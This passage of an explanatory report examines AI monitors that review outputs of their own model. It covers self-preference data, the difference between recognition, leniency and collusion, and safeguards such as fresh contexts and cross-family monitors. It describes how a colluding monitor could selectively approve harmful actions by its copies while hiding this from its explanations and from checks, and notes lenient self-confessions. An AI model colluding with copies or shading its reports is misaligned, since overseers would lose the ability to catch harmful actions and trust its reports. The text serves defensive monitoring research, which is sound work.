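| Llama 3.2 3B, 3.1 8B, 3.1 70B, 3.3 70B | −12.6, 0.3, 7.3, 23.3 |
| Gemma 2: 9B, 27B | −5.9, 0.9 |

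This result is suggestive because the control rules out the most obvious alternative explanation, but it rests on few examples. Large models made few mistakes, which left only 50 questions for the largest Qwen model. On a set of mathematics problems, the Llama models showed no positive bias at any size. Larger models might also write more persuasive arguments for their wrong answers, or hold more firmly to the beliefs behind them, without recognizing their own text any better.

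Recent models differ widely in how much they favor their own work when acting as judges. *K-Bench* (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5 score runs by AI agents, including their own, without telling them which model was responsible. The benchmark measures how much higher a judge rates itself than the other models, then subtracts the same gap calculated from the other judges' scores. This removes the effects of the judge's general strictness and its real lead in quality. The excess was 0.11 points for Grok 4.5 and 0.83 points for GPT-5.6 Sol, and the latter is roughly twice the gap between the top two models on the leaderboard. GPT-5.6 Sol was also the strictest judge overall, so a developer who saw only its average scores could have taken it for a demanding monitor and missed that it was easier on itself.

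### Recognition, leniency and collusion

A monitor can recognize work by another copy of the same model without being lenient, and it can be lenient without colluding. To recognize the work, it needs evidence of who produced it and some way to use that evidence. It can then still judge the work fairly, as a teacher might recognize a student's handwriting and give the essay the grade it deserves.

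A monitor is lenient only if something linked to authorship raises its rating. This could be the text's position in the conversation, familiar wording, or a mistaken belief that the monitor shares with the model it is checking. The monitor doesn't need to have a goal or identify the author. Its errors may also be indiscriminate. It then approves a planted bad action about as readily as a real one, so a suitable test will expose the problem.

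Collusion requires much more than leniency. The monitor must have a goal that approving the action would serve, and must expect the copy it is monitoring to share that goal. It must let through only selected actions, so that it doesn't fail checks, and do this consistently over many decisions without revealing it in its explanations. Models trained to recognize their own text can learn to favor it, which makes them lenient but doesn't give them a reason to deceive anyone.

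Khullar and colleagues found leniency in models that were very unlikely to be scheming, and they draw two lessons from this. First, a model shown to have no hidden aims may still fail in ways that look like collusion. Second, a monitor that lets its own harmful actions through is not necessarily scheming. A developer who discovers such a failure should first move the review to a fresh context. If the leniency disappears, the conversation format was probably responsible, although a scheming monitor might also stop being lenient because it can no longer tell that the actions were its own.

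Most tests of self-recognition measure whether a model can recognize its own text, but a monitor could learn whose work it is judging in other ways. A monitor that picks out its own text no better than chance might still be instructed to review changes by "another instance of the assistant". A pull request might carry the agent's account name, and a transcript might include a system prompt that names the model. If the monitor continues the agent's own conversation, the work appears in the assistant's turns, as though the monitor had written it. Poor text recognition therefore does not guarantee that a monitor is impartial or unable to collude.

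Explicit labels saying who wrote an output seem to have little effect on current monitors' ratings, but a model with a reason to help its copies might use such labels very differently. Any monitor that could reliably recognize its copies' work would weaken safety tests that depend on planted examples.

### What an overestimated monitor can miss

A developer who tests a monitor only on other models' actions may underestimate how many of an agent's harmful actions it will miss. Suppose the monitor catches 95% of the harmful actions in a fixed set that other models produced. The developer then expects it to miss 50 of every 1,000 harmful actions the agent takes. But if it catches only 80% of the agent's own harmful actions, it will miss 200. The developer has no easy way to notice the extra 150, because the monitor has approved them and nobody reviews approved actions.

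The fall in AUROC that Khullar and colleagues measured could have a larger effect than this. If a monitor's scores for good and bad patches follow bell curves of equal width, then at an AUROC of 0.99 it can catch 95% of bad patches while wrongly flagging 5% of good ones. At 0.89, a threshold that still flags 5% of good patches would catch only about 54% of bad ones. The developer could lower the threshold to catch 95%, but the monitor would then flag about 46% of good patches, and someone would have to check them all. Real ratings are whole numbers that often bunch together, so these percentages are rough.

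### Four safeguards and their costs

| Safeguard | What it helps with | Main cost | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh context | Leniency caused by the conversation format | The monitor must process the transcript again | Familiar wording and shared mistakes |
| Validation on the model's own outputs | Overestimating how much the monitor catches | Collecting and labeling the model's own failures | The bias itself |
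| Paraphrasing | Favoritism based on style | An extra step that can change the evidence | Shared beliefs |
| Monitor from another family | Favoritism and some shared blind spots | A second model that may be weaker | Mistakes that many models make |

Khullar and colleagues say the failures they found are relatively easy to avoid by moving the transcript and the action into a new context. Developers are tempted to have the monitor continue the agent's conversation instead, because it can then reuse the internal values already computed for that conversation. In a new context, the monitor has to process everything again, which takes a lot of compute when the transcript is very long. The developer could send only the final action, but that might leave out the instructions that show why the action is harmful.

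A fresh context may improve ordinary reviews only slightly. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, planted 150 errors in 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6 and had the same model look for them. Song scored the reviews with F1, which combines the share of errors found with the share of reported errors that are correct. Reviews in a fresh session scored 28.6%, and single reviews in the original session scored 27.1%, a difference that could easily be chance. Only a second review in the original session was clearly worse, at 21.7%.

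The planted errors may have hidden some of the benefit because the model had not made them itself. In this respect, the test resembles those in which Khullar and colleagues found little bias. Song also discarded one batch of reviews because its records could not be verified. With that batch included, the advantage over a single review would have been statistically significant. The study cites stronger evidence from Tsui, who found that 14 open models often failed to correct errors in their own output but corrected identical errors when they came from an outside source. This "blind spot" rate averaged 64.5%.

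**Validation on the model's own outputs.** A developer can have the model generate actions, label them, and measure the monitor on them in exactly the format it will use in practice. St. Amand and colleagues give similar advice about self-recognition, which they found to vary with the subject, the question and the position of the text. This shows how many harmful actions the monitor misses and lets the developer choose a threshold accordingly, though it doesn't make the monitor fairer.

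Finding enough failures is difficult. A well-behaved model rarely leaks documents, so a developer may have to provoke bad actions, as Khullar and colleagues did with their unsafe comments. Provoked failures may not resemble natural ones. Someone must also decide which actions were harmful, and few tasks come with automatic tests as those in SWE-bench do. The developer has to repeat this work whenever the model changes, because the old examples are then another model's outputs.

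Paraphrasing a text can remove wording that is familiar to a monitor. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* cites a study in which rewriting both answers in the same style reduced self-preference by a third to a half. A model other than the monitor should do the paraphrasing, because Mahbub and Feng got poor results when the judge did it.

Even small edits have mixed effects. Two-word changes raised overall accuracy for six of nine judges, counting both pairs where the judge's own answer was right and pairs where it was wrong. But accuracy fell 2.8 percentage points for DeepSeek-V3, one of the stronger judges, so the edits can also make a judge reject its own correct answers.

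Paraphrasing is riskier when the monitor has to find a subtle flaw. Mahbub and Feng also had a model rewrite programs in a different style, and judges became more accurate about rivals' correct solutions in most pairings. About 2% of the rewritten programs no longer produced the same output, and the researchers discarded them. A monitor in use can't discard anything, because it has to judge the code that will run. If the rewriting removed a vulnerability, the monitor could approve a program that still contained it. Showing the monitor both versions in separate contexts and investigating any disagreement would be safest, but it would require a second review.

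Mahbub and Feng recommend that a model under evaluation should not serve as its own judge. A monitor from another developer would not be reviewing its own text, so it would have none to favor, and it may notice different mistakes. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), Song's follow-up to the review experiment, compared Claude's reviews with those of GPT-5.4 and two Gemini models. One fresh review by Claude and one by a different model together found 56.7% of the planted errors, while two fresh reviews by Claude found 42.7%.

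The improvement may reflect GPT-5.4's ability more than its independence, since two reviews by GPT-5.4 did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small model, did no better than Claude reviewing its own work. Models from different families also share mistakes. Song cites a study of more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had more errors in common.

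*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) shows that a different model can be a poor monitor even when it has no reason to favor the author. Ten recent models reviewed equal numbers of correct and incorrect programs written by all ten. Seven lenient reviewers, including four Claude models, accepted between 77% and 95% of the incorrect programs. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 and GPT-5.6 were strict, but they rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones. No reviewer had a balanced accuracy above about 57.5%.

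The other three lenient reviewers were Moonshot's Kimi K3 and two versions of Zhipu's GLM-5.3. According to Desai and colleagues, recent Claude models tend to mistake text from these developers' models for Claude's, and both developers reportedly trained on Claude's outputs. The reviewers may be lenient for unrelated reasons, but the overlap suggests that a model from a different company is not necessarily independent.

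For most uses, a fresh context is the obvious place to start, since it removes the largest bias in Khullar and colleagues' study and requires only more computation. Developers can then validate the monitor on the model's own outputs to see whether that was enough. Where a missed action could do serious harm, a second monitor of similar ability from another model family is probably worth the expense, provided the developer tests it on the same outputs and doesn't assume it will catch what the first one misses.

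### When recognizing one's own work helps

Developers might want to keep self-recognition even if they could eliminate it. St. Amand and colleagues mention, as one benefit, that it could help a model resist prefills, false assistant messages that make the model seem to have agreed to something harmful. Llama 3.1 70B detected prefills by comparing the answer with the stored question, so a model may not need a distinctive style to notice them.

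An agent might also notice that someone had added a line to its notes, such as "the user has approved all payments," if the line didn't match the rest of its writing. It should still check the approval against a log, because an attacker could imitate its style.

Recognition could make monitoring fairer. A monitor that recognized the work of a copy of itself, and honestly reported this, could pass the case to a model from another family, much as a judge steps aside from a relative's trial. This would protect against unintended leniency but not against collusion, because the developer would have to trust the monitor's report.

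Some forms of monitoring also depend on the original conversation. Researchers have tried asking models to confess to anything they did wrong after they finish a task. A copy in a fresh context could examine the result but would lack the internal values the model computed while acting, which may hold information about what it intended. Khullar and colleagues' results imply that models may judge themselves too leniently when they confess. Developers who use confessions should therefore test them on the model's own misbehavior and treat an admission as stronger evidence than a denial.
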